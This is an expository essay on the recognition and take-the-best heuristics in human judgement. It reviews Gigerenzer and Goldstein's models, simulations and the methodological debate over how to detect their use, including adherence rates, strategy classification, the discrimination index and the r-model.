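# The recognition and take-the-best heuristics: are they psychologically plausible, and do people use them?

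## What do the two heuristics say about how people judge?

The recognition heuristic and take-the-best are simple rules of thumb for judging which of two objects scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published them in the 1990s, building on earlier work by Gigerenzer with Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting. Someone using the recognition heuristic picks the city they have heard of over the one they haven't. Someone using take-the-best goes through what they know about the two cities, starting with the most reliable kind of fact, and decides by the first fact that differs between them. With either rule, the person bases the judgement on a single piece of information and ignores everything else they know.

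Psychologists and economists had long modelled judgement on statistics, assuming that a person gathers the relevant facts, gives each a weight and combines them, much as a multiple regression does. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, started instead from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people have limited time and knowledge and settle for a procedure that is good enough. Simon's idea had stayed rather vague, and they wanted procedures exact enough to run on a computer. With their colleagues they later described an "adaptive toolbox" of distinct strategies from which people select one to suit the task, though other psychologists think a single adjustable mechanism would be enough.

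### The task and the two rules

The standard question takes the form "Which city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne?" Some people can answer such a question without a heuristic. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave the example of someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, and so deduces that Bonn is larger. The heuristics are for people who cannot deduce the answer and have to rely on cues, which are features that give imperfect information about size. For example, having a team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, is a cue because cities with a team tend to be large.

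The validity of the football cue is calculated from the pairs of cities in which only one has a team. It is R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the city with the team is larger (right inferences) and W is the number in which it is smaller (wrong inferences). Gigerenzer and Goldstein put this validity at .87 for German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, are not counted, so a cue can be highly valid and still of little use. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 in the same set of cities, but it separates only 2% of the pairs.

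Each heuristic consists of a rule for searching, a rule for stopping the search and a rule for deciding. For the recognition heuristic they are:

- Search: check whether you recognise each of the two names.
- Stop: if you recognise exactly one, look for nothing further.
- Decide: infer that the recognised object has the higher value.

When recognised objects tend to have lower values, a person using the recognition heuristic infers that the recognised object of a pair has the lower value. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, treat recognition as all or nothing. A city someone has seen once in a headline counts the same as one they have read about for years. If a person recognises both names or neither, they cannot use the heuristic.

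For take-the-best they are:

- Search: look up the cues one at a time, from the most valid to the least valid.
- Stop: end the search at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that it distinguishes the two objects.
- Decide: choose the object that this cue favours, and guess if no cue discriminates.

In the 1996 version of take-the-best, a cue discriminates when the person knows that one city has the feature and does not know that the other has it. They may know that the other city lacks the feature, or they may not know either way. Suppose someone's best cue is whether a city has ever hosted a major exposition, and they don't know this for either city. They move on to the next cue, whether the city has a Bundesliga team. They know that one city has a team and don't know about the other, so they stop there and choose the city with the team. They may also know that the other city is a state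 capital with a university, but they would not use this knowledge under take-the-best because they have already stopped searching. The rule assumes that they already have the cues in some order of validity, and how they would get that order is a separate problem.

Two further quantities describe how well a person can expect to do. The recognition validity, α, is the cue validity of recognition, meaning the share of pairs with exactly one recognised object in which that object has the higher value. In a pilot study of 26 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found an α of about .80 for German cities. The knowledge validity, β, is the share of correct judgements when the person recognises both objects. An experimenter has to observe the person's judgements to find β, but can work out α without them, from a list of the names the person recognises. A high α is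 therefore no evidence that the person uses recognition to judge.

Together, the two validities yield the odd prediction that people who recognise fewer objects can judge more accurately. Goldstein and Gigerenzer consider 100 cities, which form 4,950 possible pairs, with an α of .8 and a β of .6. Someone who recognises all 100 must always rely on knowledge and gets 60% of the pairs right. For someone who recognises only 50 cities, exactly one name is familiar in 2,500 of the pairs, and recognition gives 2,000 right answers there. Knowledge gives 735 right answers in the 1,225 pairs where both names are familiar, and guessing gives about 612 in the 1,225 where neither is. The total is nearly 68%. With constant validities, this "less-is-more effect" appears whenever α exceeds β. But Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011) point out in *The recognition heuristic* that the effect shrinks a good deal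 if people who recognise more objects also know more about them.

### Rivals that add the cues up

Two other strategies require a person to look at all the cues. In the weighted-additive strategy, the person weights each cue by its validity, adds up the weights of the cues that favour each object, and chooses the object with the larger sum. In tallying, the person ignores the weights and counts the cues that favour each object, which is easy arithmetic.

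A small example with four cues, whose validities are .9, .8, .7 and .6, shows how the strategies differ. A cue with a validity of .5 is no better than a coin toss, so it makes sense to weight each cue by its validity minus .5, which gives weights of .4, .3, .2 and .1. An object's profile is a row of ones and zeros, so 1000 describes an object with only the most valid cue in its favour. Object A always has this profile, and object B's profile varies.

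| A against B | Take-the-best | Weighted-additive (validity minus .5) | Weighted-additive (raw validity) | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 against 0011 | A | A (.4 to .3) | B (.9 to 1.3) | B (1 to 2) |
| 1000 against 0110 | A | B (.4 to .5) | B (.9 to 1.5) | B (1 to 2) |

With the corrected weights, a choice of A over 0011 is evidence against tallying but doesn't distinguish take-the-best from the weighted-additive strategy. Only the pair with 0110 does that. The column for raw validities shows that the choice of weights changes what the weighted-additive strategy predicts. Any two raw validities above .5 add up to more than 1, so two such cues outweigh any single cue. An experimenter who uses raw validities as weights will therefore treat a choice of A over 0011 as evidence for take-the-best, even though a person using the more sensible corrected weights would also choose A. Gigerenzer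 and Goldstein used raw validities for the weighted rivals in their own comparison.

Take-the-best is noncompensatory, meaning that no combination of lower-ranked cues can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Tallying is compensatory, and so in general is the weighted-additive strategy. But the weighted-additive strategy also behaves in a noncompensatory way if each weight is greater than the sum of all the later ones. (If they were equal, the lower cues could still force a tie.) Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* states this condition and gives the weights 1, .5, .25 and .125 as an example. An object with only the top cue scores 1 and beats an object with all the others, which scores .875. The weights in the table fail the condition at the first step, because .4 is less than .3 + .2 + .1. When the condition holds and the cues are yes-or-no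 features, a person who adds up all the cues will make the same choices as a person who stops at the first discriminating cue.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer made the noncompensatory claim in a strong form for the recognition heuristic, holding that a person who recognises one object searches for no other information about it, so nothing else can reverse the choice. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, separates the hypothesis that people consider nothing beyond recognition from the hypothesis that nothing beyond recognition can overturn their choice. The first could be false while the second is true, since someone might well recall that a recognised city has no football team and choose the city anyway.

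### From a familiarity cue to a rule of its own

Recognition was at first treated as one cue among several. In 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues listed five cues that might come to mind about German cities, including football teams, licence plates and, last, a "familiarity cue", whether one has heard of one city and not of the other. They expected people to stop at the first usable cue when they face many questions or other time pressure and when most cues fail to separate the objects. They thought these conditions were typical of general-knowledge quizzes, but did not claim then that people always stop at the first usable cue.

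A failed experiment changed their view, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recount in *The recognition heuristic*. Hoffrage needed a hard and an easy set of questions for his dissertation, so he gave German students questions about American and German cities. The students did slightly better on the American ones. The group puzzled over this for days until a colleague, Anton Kühberger, pointed to the familiarity cue. The students had heard of nearly all the German cities, so recognition could not help them there, but not recognizing some of the American cities gave them useful information.

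In the 1996 paper, recognition became the first step of take-the-best. A person who recognises only one of two cities chooses it, one who recognises neither guesses, and one who recognises both goes on to the other cues. Goldstein and Gigerenzer presented this step as a heuristic in its own right in 1999, and more fully in 2002. Pachur and colleagues, who include both men, explain that recognition has to come before the other cues because a person can recall nothing about a city they have never heard of.

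For the same reason, Gigerenzer and Goldstein restrict the rules to inference from memory, in which a person must recall the cue values, and exclude inference from givens, in which an experimenter displays them. A shopper who doesn't recognise a product can still read the facts on its label, so recognition no longer has priority. Pachur and colleagues put such cases outside the recognition heuristic's domain. In 2011 Gigerenzer and Goldstein named two further conditions for this heuristic: α must be substantial, and people must have come to recognise the objects in ordinary life, before entering the laboratory.

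The argument is weaker for take-the-best. After recognition, none of its steps depends on memory, and anyone can go down a printed table from the best cue to the worst and stop at the first difference. The case for the restriction is that looking things up in memory takes time and effort, which stopping early reduces, whereas a table can be read at a glance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein add that experiments with displayed information often use invented objects, to exclude the incomplete personal knowledge that their rules use as input. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reports that researchers commonly assume noncompensatory strategies play only a minor role when the information is on display. The restriction is reasonable, but it puts the experiments that are easiest to control outside the theory's scope.

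### What the 1996 simulations showed

The 1996 paper is best known for comparing take-the-best with rules that use all the information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised from none to all of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and who knew from none to all of those recognised cities' values on nine cues. They created 500 simulated people for each combination of recognition and knowledge and tested each person on all 3,403 possible pairs of cities. They chose the recognised cities so that α stayed at about .80.

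Averaged over the levels of knowledge, take-the-best gave the right answer in 65.8% of pairs. Multiple regression reached 65.7%, tallying 65.6%, and tallying weighted by validity 65.8%. Two linear rules that also counted missing features against a city scored only about 62%. They often picked a city the simulated person had never heard of over a known city that the person knew lacked many of the features. The gap closed once Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules put recognition first. Take-the-best also used less information, needing on average 5.9 of the 20 cue values for a pair (nine cues and recognition, for two cities), while its competitors used all of them.

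This result was striking in 1996, and later tests largely support it. *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* (Bishop, 2006) reviews a comparison that used 20 real-world data sets and tested each method on cases it had not been fitted to. Take-the-best was right 71% of the time, multiple regression 68% and a more elaborate Bayesian network 74%.

No person judged any pair of cities in the 1996 contest. Everything except the students' recognition data was simulated, and the simulated people were given the cues in their true order of validity without having to learn it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cited earlier experiments in the rules' favour, but for the contest itself they wrote that "we assume that the model is descriptively valid". A variant of take-the-best that looked up cues in random order scored 64.7%, only about one percentage point less than take-the-best, so the rule's accuracy gives little reason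 to think that people search in order of validity.

Whether a rule is accurate is a separate question from whether people use it. Bishop observes that statisticians already knew of simple rules that predict well but that nobody naturally follows. The new idea in the work of Gigerenzer and his colleagues was that people follow such rules by default, and Bishop thinks the research would lose much of its appeal if people did so only occasionally.

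Saying that people use a heuristic can mean that it predicts which object they choose, or that it describes the mental steps behind the choice, including what they look up, in what order, and when they stop. The first claim can be true when the second is false. In Şimşek's study of 51 natural data sets, with all features reduced to yes or no, a linear rule gave the same answer as its most heavily weighted cue that differed between the two objects in 96% of pairs in the median data set. So on most everyday questions, a person who weighs everything and a person who stops at one cue will give the same answer. Likewise, the good fit of a model that adds up cues does not show that people add them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that a regression on all nine cues fitted the city populations very well, but pointed out that take-the-best matched its accuracy.

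Proponents have not always been clear about which claim they were making. Pohl notes that Goldstein and Gigerenzer were reluctant to write that people "use" the recognition heuristic, although its description in terms of searching, stopping and deciding reads like an account of mental steps, which should allow predictions about response times. More recent statements are bolder. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) defines heuristics as simple rules that experts and laypeople rely on when they decide under uncertainty.

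## What would show that someone uses a heuristic, and does not merely choose as it predicts?

In *Reconsidering "evidence" for fast and frugal heuristics* (2010), the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig invented a nonsense heuristic to show what is wrong with a common measure of whether people use a heuristic. Pohl reports that the nonsense heuristic still accounted for a significant proportion of people's choices. Taken at face value, this result would mean that people judge by a rule that makes no sense.

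The adherence rate is the share of applicable trials on which a person chooses what a heuristic predicts. Researchers have reported adherence rates for the recognition heuristic from the start, and Pohl notes that they were typically 90% or higher. Even rates this high don't show that people use the heuristic, because they could make the same choices for other reasons.

A rule can match people's choices without anyone following it, because the rule and the people are both right more often than chance. Suppose a person judges a share p of the pairs correctly, a cue points to the right city in a share v of them, and the person's mistakes are independent of the cue's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pv + (1 − p)(1 − v). This exceeds one half by 2(p − ½)(v − ½), so any valid cue will agree more often than not with anyone who judges better than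 chance. Someone who is right 75% of the time will match a cue with a validity of .70, even if they never use it, on 60% of the pairs.

The overlap is greater still with recognition, because people who recognise a city often know other reasons to choose it. Hilbig and Richter give the example of Boston in *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*. Someone who recognises the name probably also knows that Boston has famous universities and lies in the populous north-east, and may choose it for those reasons. Hilbig (2010) describes the extreme case in *Precise models deserve precise measures*. If a person always consults further knowledge, and that knowledge always favours the recognised city, their adherence rate is 100% even though they never use the recognition heuristic.

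Guessing also inflates the rate at which choices agree with the rule. Pohl gives the example of a 70% rate. If the 30% of choices that disagree with the rule are guesses, then about another 30% are guesses that happen to agree with it, which leaves only 40% that might come from using the rule. Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *Bayesian strategy assessment in multi-attribute decision making*, concluded that counting the choices that fit a model "tells us almost nothing about the underlying strategy".

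Adherence would matter more if the heuristics were only "as-if" models. An as-if model relates the cues a person has to the judgement they make, without specifying what happens in between. Researchers often build one through structural modelling, in which they regress a person's judgements on the cue values and interpret the weights as the importance of each cue. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, credits this method with showing that people's more or less intuitive judgements behave like weighted sums, but it is of limited use for distinguishing mental processes that lead to the same judgements. According to Pohl, the heuristics were meant to replace as-if models with more precise descriptions of the process. A match between choices and predictions supports a process model only if other plausible processes would have led to different choices.

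### Questions on which the strategies disagree

An experimenter can tell the strategies apart by asking about pairs for which they predict different choices. In the earlier example with four cues, take-the-best selects 1000 over 0110, while tallying and the weighted-additive strategy with corrected weights both select 0110. A person who keeps choosing 1000 is not adding up the cues with those weights.

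People who choose as a heuristic predicts might instead be adding up cues, with some weighted more heavily than others. *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* contains a simple case of this. A person recognises one of two products, and further information favours that product, is missing, or favours the other product. The recognition heuristic predicts that the person will always choose the recognised product. So does a weighted-additive strategy that gives recognition more weight than the further information. If recognition has less weight, the same strategy predicts a switch when the information favours the other product. Consistent switching is therefore evidence against the recognition heuristic, but people who don't switch could be using either strategy.

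The experimenter also has to know which cue values the person has in mind, so must either display them or teach them beforehand. When people judge real cities from whatever they know, Hilbig counts only three usable pieces of information per trial: which cities appeared (with their true sizes), which of them the person recognises, and which one they chose. Researchers have developed two measures for such experiments, the discrimination index and the r-model. Both rely on the fact that a person with further knowledge will follow recognition more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

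Group averages can mislead about individuals, even when the questions are well chosen. Richter and Späth (2006), in *Recognition is used as one cue among others in judgment and decision making*, taught German participants whether certain American cities they recognised had an international airport. Participants chose a recognised city with an airport over an unrecognised city 98% of the time, and a recognised city without one 82% of the time. The drop suggests that people weigh the airport against recognition. But Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, report that 17 of the 28 participants chose the recognised city without an airport on at least 31 of 32 trials. The other 11 must then have averaged between 54% and 59%, close to chance.

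Looking at individuals doesn't remove the confound, though. A participant who chose the recognised city 32 times out of 32 may have known other things in its favour that outweighed the missing airport. Hilbig and Richter object that Brighton and Gigerenzer, by counting as they do, assume what is in dispute, that people use the recognition heuristic whenever they choose the recognised city.

### Classifying one person by hand

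Bröder and Schiffer's method uses pairs on which the strategies predict different choices, and examines each person's choices separately. For each strategy on a list, the researcher calculates how probable the person's whole pattern of choices would be if they were using it, then assigns them to the strategy that makes the pattern most probable. The method assumes that people depart from their strategy on some share of trials, through inattention or a wrong key press, and that this error rate is the same for every type of pair.

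A person might answer 20 questions of the type 1000 against 0011 and 20 of the type 1000 against 0110. Suppose they choose object A (1000) in 19 questions of the first type and 16 of the second.

| Strategy | Predicted choices on the two types | Choices that depart from it | Error rate | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A, A | 1 + 4 = 5 | .125 | −15.1 |
| Weighted-additive (validity minus .5) | A, B | 1 + 16 = 17 | .425 | −27.3 |
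| Tallying | B, B | 19 + 16 = 35 | .5 | −27.7 |
| Guessing | none | none | .5 | −27.7 |

For take-the-best, 5 departures in 40 choices give an error rate of .125. The log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices) is then 35 × ln(.875) + 5 × ln(.125), or −15.1. The same arithmetic would give tallying an error rate of .875, but someone who departs from a strategy seven times out of eight is not using it, so the rate is limited to one half. With that limit, tallying does no better than guessing. The log-likelihood for take-the-best is 12.2 higher than for the weighted-additive strategy, which makes the person's choices about 200,000 times more probable under take-the-best.

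Assuming a constant error rate makes it possible to detect errors that fall into a pattern. A second person might choose 1000 on all 20 questions of the first type and on 10 of the 20 of the second. Take-the-best matches 75% of these choices, but all the mismatches are on the second type, where take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy predict different choices. A goodness-of-fit test compares the single error rate with a separate rate for each type of pair. The test statistic is 17.3 for this person, and anything above 3.8 is enough to reject take-the-best at the usual 5% level. The weighted-additive strategy also matches 75% of the choices and fails by the same margin. For the first person the statistic is only 2.2, so take-the-best is not rejected.

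Even for the first person, the odds of 200,000 to 1 hold only against the rivals in the table. Suppose the researcher adds a weighted-additive strategy with weights of 1, .5, .25 and .125. Someone using it would choose 1000 over both 0011 and 0110, so its log-likelihood is also −15.1, and more questions of these two types could not separate it from take-the-best. Now suppose that people who add up cues make fewer errors when the sums are further apart. With these weights, the sums differ by .625 on the first type of pair and by .25 on the second, so errors should be more common on the second type, as they were. If this rival has a separate error rate for each type, its log-likelihood rises to −14.0. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises a model for each adjustable quantity, still favours take-the-best, but only by about 2 to 1.

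Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, examined what happens when the true strategy is missing from the list. They simulated 1,000 people who compared two objects cue by cue and chose the first to collect three favourable cues, with 10% errors. They then classified these people as users of take-the-best, the weighted-additive strategy or tallying. About 85% came out as users of take-the-best or the weighted-additive strategy, in nearly equal numbers, and nearly always with what looked like solid evidence. The simulated people had been guessing on the one type of question that separated those two strategies, so their classification depended on which way 30 coin tosses happened to lean. (Thirty tosses come out exactly even about 14% of the time, which probably explains the 15% who stayed unclassified.)

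Moshagen and Hilbig propose requiring a strategy to pass a goodness-of-fit test before it enters the comparison. With this requirement, the method correctly left unclassified 95.5% of the simulated people who had used no strategy on the list. It also failed to classify some who had used a listed strategy, but only between 6% and 10% of them.

A strategy that fits people's choices may still be the wrong one. Moshagen and Hilbig cite Peter Wason's work on how people look for the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 8. People tend to test a specific rule like doubling, which fits perfectly, when the actual rule may be as general as "three numbers". Take-the-best is like the specific rule, because the weighted-additive strategy can produce the same choices with one set of weights, and the same choices as tallying with another. Glöckner concludes that when researchers classify people by their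 choices alone, the shares they report for take-the-best and tallying are upper limits.

### Response times and records of search

Strategies that lead to the same choices may still take different amounts of time. Glöckner extended the classification to use decision times and confidence ratings as well as choices. In his example, a person answers six types of question, each time choosing between two products on the advice of four advisers who differ in reliability.

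Someone using take-the-best should be equally quick on the five types in which the best adviser favours one product. They should be slower on the sixth, because they have to consult advisers further down the list, and less confident, because a less valid cue decides the choice. Someone who deliberately calculates weighted sums does the same arithmetic every time, so their decision times should not vary, and their confidence should grow with the difference between the sums. Glöckner also includes a parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network model in which a person weighs all the cues at once until they reach a coherent preference. It predicts the same choices as the weighted sums on all six types, but it predicts the longest decision times when the best adviser disagrees with the other three.

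These tests depend on assumptions about how long mental steps take, and they can mislead if the theory leaves out a step. Pachur (2011), in *The limited value of precise tests of the recognition heuristic*, gives an example. If people ignore everything else they know about a recognised city, how much they know should not affect how fast they choose it. Hilbig and Pohl found in 2009 that people chose faster when they had further knowledge of the city, and inferred that people use this knowledge in the judgement. But people also tend to recognise a name faster when they know more about the city, and the recognition heuristic does not specify how long recognition takes. Erdfelder, Küpper-Tetzel and Mattern (2011), whom Pachur cites, combined the heuristic with a model of recognition memory and could account for the same response times without assuming that people use the further knowledge. To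 decide between the two explanations, a researcher needs to measure how quickly people recognise each name and allow for it.

Experimenters can also record what people look up, a method called process tracing. Typically, the cue values are hidden behind boxes on a screen, and the person opens them one at a time with the mouse. Someone using take-the-best should look up one cue at a time for both objects and stop at the first cue on which they differ. Someone who tallies should look up all the cues for one object and then all the cues for the other.

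A record of which cues a person looked up can rule out some strategies. Someone who never looked up the third cue can't have used its value, and someone who regularly stops at the first cue that differs between the options is not adding up all the cues. Looking up every cue is much weaker evidence that a person used them all, because they may still decide by the best cue alone.

Having to open the boxes one by one can also change how people decide. According to Glöckner, it prevents quick comparisons and an overall impression of the two objects, so it hinders people who would otherwise judge intuitively. Recording eye movements while all the information is visible interferes less. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein restricted their claims to inference from memory, and neither method can record what people recall. Researchers have to infer that search from response times.

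### Does a model fail only when a rival predicts better?

Every measure has faults, so researchers disagree about how much contrary evidence should count against a heuristic. In 2011, two pairs of researchers debated this question using the data from Richter and Späth's 28 participants.

Hilbig and Richter estimated that participants judged by recognition alone on 80% of the relevant trials, well below their average adherence rate of 91%. They then tested each participant against a value of 96% and rejected the recognition heuristic for 20 of the 28. They conceded that this test might be too strict, since people make slips, and ran a second comparison that gave the heuristic its own error rate. In that comparison, the heuristic did better for 9 participants and Hilbig and Richter's measurement model did better for 12, with 7 undecided. They also found that 17 participants followed recognition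 reliably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they argue that a person who ignores all other knowledge could not do this.

Brighton and Gigerenzer object to the whole procedure. They argue that researchers should judge a model by whether a rival explains the same data better by the same standard, and that Hilbig and Richter had not specified any rival account of how people decide. They call the 96% threshold unrealistic, because even prospect theory, the best-known model of risky choice, typically predicts only 75% to 80% of choices between two options. They also cite a contest run by Gigerenzer and four colleagues, in which none of five compensatory models predicted people's inferences better than the recognition heuristic.

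Brighton and Gigerenzer are right that evidence against the recognition heuristic does not show that people weigh recognition against other cues. A participant who rejects a recognised city may be tallying, or deciding only by whether it has an airport. Hilbig and Richter say their results confirm that recognition is "used as one cue among others", but their analysis does not support so strong a conclusion.

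The comparison with prospect theory is less convincing, because the 96% is the share of judgements that a person makes by recognition alone, while the 75% to 80% is the share of choices that a model predicts. Choices in this experiment are also easy to predict. The recognition validity was .88 and the knowledge validity only .59, so almost any sensible strategy will usually favour the recognised city, as Hilbig and Richter point out.

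A more serious difficulty is that one strategy will always fit best, even if none of those compared is close to the truth. The simulated people in Moshagen and Hilbig's study used a strategy that was not among those compared, yet most of them were still classified with confidence. The choice of rival models can also reverse the result. Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, compared models using choices, response times and confidence. Parallel constraint satisfaction models described 77.5% of the participants better than the recognition heuristic or take-the-best did, as Glöckner and Bröder (2014) report in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues*. Hilbig attributes the opposite results of the two comparisons at least partly to their very different rival models. The experiments also differed, since Glöckner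 and Bröder displayed the additional cues.

Brighton and Gigerenzer also apply their distinction between process models and models of behaviour unevenly. They dismiss Hilbig and Richter's measurement model because it doesn't specify how people process information. But the contest they rely on scored models by how well they predicted people's inferences, and a good score is compatible with several processes. The contest still provides some evidence, because all five rivals contained the recognition heuristic as a special case. They could therefore always fit past choices at least as well as the heuristic, and could do worse only at predicting new ones. None did better, which suggests that, on those data, allowing for people to weigh other cues improved prediction little.

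Hilbig and Richter are at least right that some predictions can be shown to be false without comparing the heuristic to a rival model. If people ignore everything beyond recognition, they should choose against it only by mistake, and these mistakes should be as common when recognition is right as when it is wrong. Moshagen and Hilbig argue more generally for excluding any model that does not fit the data, however it compares with other models, though they admit that the misfit may come from a side assumption that has little to do with the model's main idea.

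The recognition heuristic depends on one such side assumption, that people either recognise a name or don't. Suppose that some names are so faintly familiar that people are unsure whether they recognise them, and sometimes guess. Faintly familiar cities will tend to be the smaller ones, for which recognition is more often misleading. People would then depart from recognition more often when it is wrong, even if they used no other cue. The pattern in Hilbig and Richter's 17 participants therefore counts against the heuristic as Goldstein and Gigerenzer stated it, but doesn't prove that those people used further knowledge.

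We also can't tell from these numbers what most participants did. In the comparison that allowed for slips, 12 participants against 9 is a lead, but not a majority of the 28. Brighton and Gigerenzer counted 17 participants who almost always chose the recognised city despite the missing airport. At least six of them must be among the 17 who, over all the trials, departed from recognition more often when it was wrong. Each of these people departed from it so few times that it is hard to say whether they used the heuristic.

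Pachur defends the search for better rivals on the broader ground that researchers with precise enough measures can probably find violations of every model in the behavioural sciences. He points out that prospect theory fails on some data, as does every model of categorisation he knows of, yet researchers still learn from them. He accepts that departures from the recognition heuristic are often systematic, but wants to know how the heuristic fails and what should replace it. This is a good reason to keep working with the heuristic but a weaker reason to believe that people use it, because the most useful model available may still be wrong about what people do.

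### When does a restricted domain protect a theory from any test?

Richter and Späth ran three experiments, and Brighton and Gigerenzer accept only the one about American cities as a proper test. They argue that recognition validity was unknown or low in the other two, which were about the populations of animal species and the safety of airlines. Hilbig and Richter reply that Goldstein and Gigerenzer had said only that the heuristic is useful when recognition validity is high, which doesn't imply that people use it only then. They add that nobody had explained how people would know the recognition validity of every subject they might have to judge. Brighton and Gigerenzer answer that the heuristic was never a general-purpose rule, but concede that they cannot yet say in detail how people shift between strategies.

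It is fair to restrict a theory's domain as long as researchers can tell whether a case falls inside it without looking at the choices they want to explain. Recognition validity meets this condition because it doesn't depend on a person's judgements. The restriction also leads Brighton and Gigerenzer to predict that people will follow recognition often in the experiment with cities, and rarely or at chance level in the other two. If people followed it equally often in all three, that would be evidence against the idea that they select the heuristic when it suits the task.

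Recognition validity only has to be "substantial", and nobody has defined that as a number. Pohl adds that the validity depends on which objects and which people a researcher picks. The 20 largest Italian cities will give a different figure from the 40 largest. A researcher who decides what counts as substantial after seeing the results could exclude any unwelcome experiment. To prevent this, proponents have to set a minimum in advance and apply it to favourable results too. Pohl observes that the conditions Gigerenzer and Goldstein set in 2011 would rule out some of the supporting studies along with the critical ones.

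Hilbig describes a dilemma that better definitions won't remove. Proponents want people to judge real objects from what they already know, but then the experimenter doesn't know which cue values a person has in mind and can't use Bröder and Schiffer's method. An experimenter who teaches the cue values can use it, but proponents may reply that the experiment lies outside the heuristic's domain. Without the method, researchers can still test the theory by checking whether people follow recognition more often when it gives the right answer, but they lose their best means of finding out what people do instead of using the heuristic.

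The evaluation stage is a bigger threat to testability. In this step, which was added to the theory later, a person decides whether relying on recognition is sensible for the judgement at hand. People plausibly do this, but it lets a researcher explain away every departure from the heuristic by saying that recognition must have seemed unreliable at the time. The addition becomes testable only if proponents say beforehand what leads people to set recognition aside, so that a departure without any such reason counts against the theory.

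## How often do people judge by recognition alone?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested the recognition heuristic on 22 University of Chicago students, who judged which of two German cities had more people. Sixteen students judged all 435 pairs of the 30 largest cities, and the other six judged all 300 pairs of the 25 largest. Before or after the test, each student also ticked the cities they had heard of on a list. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, with individual rates from 73% to 100%. One student chose the recognised city in all 156 such pairs, and another in 216 of 221.

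Other researchers soon found similar rates. Pachur and colleagues cite high rates for Swiss, Belgian, Italian and British cities. They also cite a study by Snook and Cullen in which students judged which of two ice hockey players had scored more career points. The students chose the player they recognised 95% of the time, even when they knew nothing else about that player. People who forecast tennis matches, football matches and elections chose the competitor they recognised in about 80% to 90% of cases. The forecasts answer Daniel Oppenheimer's objection that people in the city experiments might have known the populations, because nobody can know a result in advance. But a forecaster may still know that one of the players has been winning lately.

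The Chicago students probably didn't know much that was useful about German cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer thought they were only somewhat better than chance at choosing between two cities they recognised. But the students could still have chosen a recognised city because of something they believed about it, even if the belief was false. In a later experiment, many Chicago students thought that Bonn was the largest city in Germany, when it was the 23rd. A student who chose Bonn over an unfamiliar city because of that belief would count as following the recognition heuristic without having used it.

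### Comparing the pairs where recognition is right and wrong

Someone who judges by recognition alone can't tell when it will mislead them, but someone with useful further knowledge should follow it more often when it is right. Two measures build on this difference. In *Recognizing Users of the Recognition Heuristic*, Hilbig and Pohl (2008) proposed the discrimination index, which is the adherence rate when recognition is right minus the rate when it is wrong. They applied it to four published experiments and a new one. Thorsten Pachur and Ralph Hertwig had proposed a similar measure, d′ ("d prime"), in 2006. They took it from signal detection theory, which is used to measure how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The measure subtracts the same two rates after converting each into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it.

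Suppose someone chooses the recognised city in 88% of the pairs where it is larger and in 72% of those where it is smaller. The discrimination index is .88 − .72 = .16. The z-scores are 1.17 and .58, so d′ is .59. Apart from chance variation, both measures should be zero for a person who uses only recognition. A value clearly above zero is evidence that the person used something else at least some of the time. But Hilbig points out that neither measure shows how often a person used the heuristic. If one person has a d′ of .5 and another has 1.2, we can't say how much more often the first person used it.

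### The r-model

To estimate the frequency directly, Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2010) developed the r-model in *One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled*. The model has four probabilities. Recognition validity is a, knowledge validity is b, the chance of guessing correctly is g, and r is the probability of judging by recognition alone. It consists of three branching diagrams, or trees, one for each kind of pair:

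- **Both cities recognised.** The person judges from knowledge and is right with probability b.
- **Neither city recognised.** The person guesses and is right with probability g.
- **One city recognised.** The recognised city is the larger with probability a. With probability r, the person chooses it and considers nothing else. With probability 1 − r, they judge from further knowledge, which leads them to the larger city with probability b.

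A person who judges from further knowledge can still end up choosing the recognised city. This happens when the recognised city is larger and their knowledge is right (probability ab), or when it is smaller and their knowledge is wrong (probability (1 − a)(1 − b)). Adding the cases in which they use the heuristic gives the adherence rate:

adherence = r + (1 − r)[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

The discrimination index follows from the same tree. When the recognised city is larger, the person chooses it with probability r + (1 − r)b. When it is smaller, the probability is r + (1 − r)(1 − b). The difference between the two is:

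discrimination index = (1 − r)(2b − 1)

The table shows what the measures would be for a recognition validity of .8 and a knowledge validity of .7.

| Probability of judging by recognition alone (r) | Adherence rate | Discrimination index | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | .40 | 1.05 |
| .3 | 73% | .28 | .78 |
| .6 | 85% | .16 | .59 |
| .9 | 96% | .04 | .41 |

A person who never uses the heuristic still has an adherence rate of 62%, and one who uses it on 60% of the pairs has a rate of almost 85%. The d′ measure is hard to interpret because even someone who uses the heuristic on 90% of the pairs has a d′ of .41 (last column), more than a third of the value for someone who never uses it.

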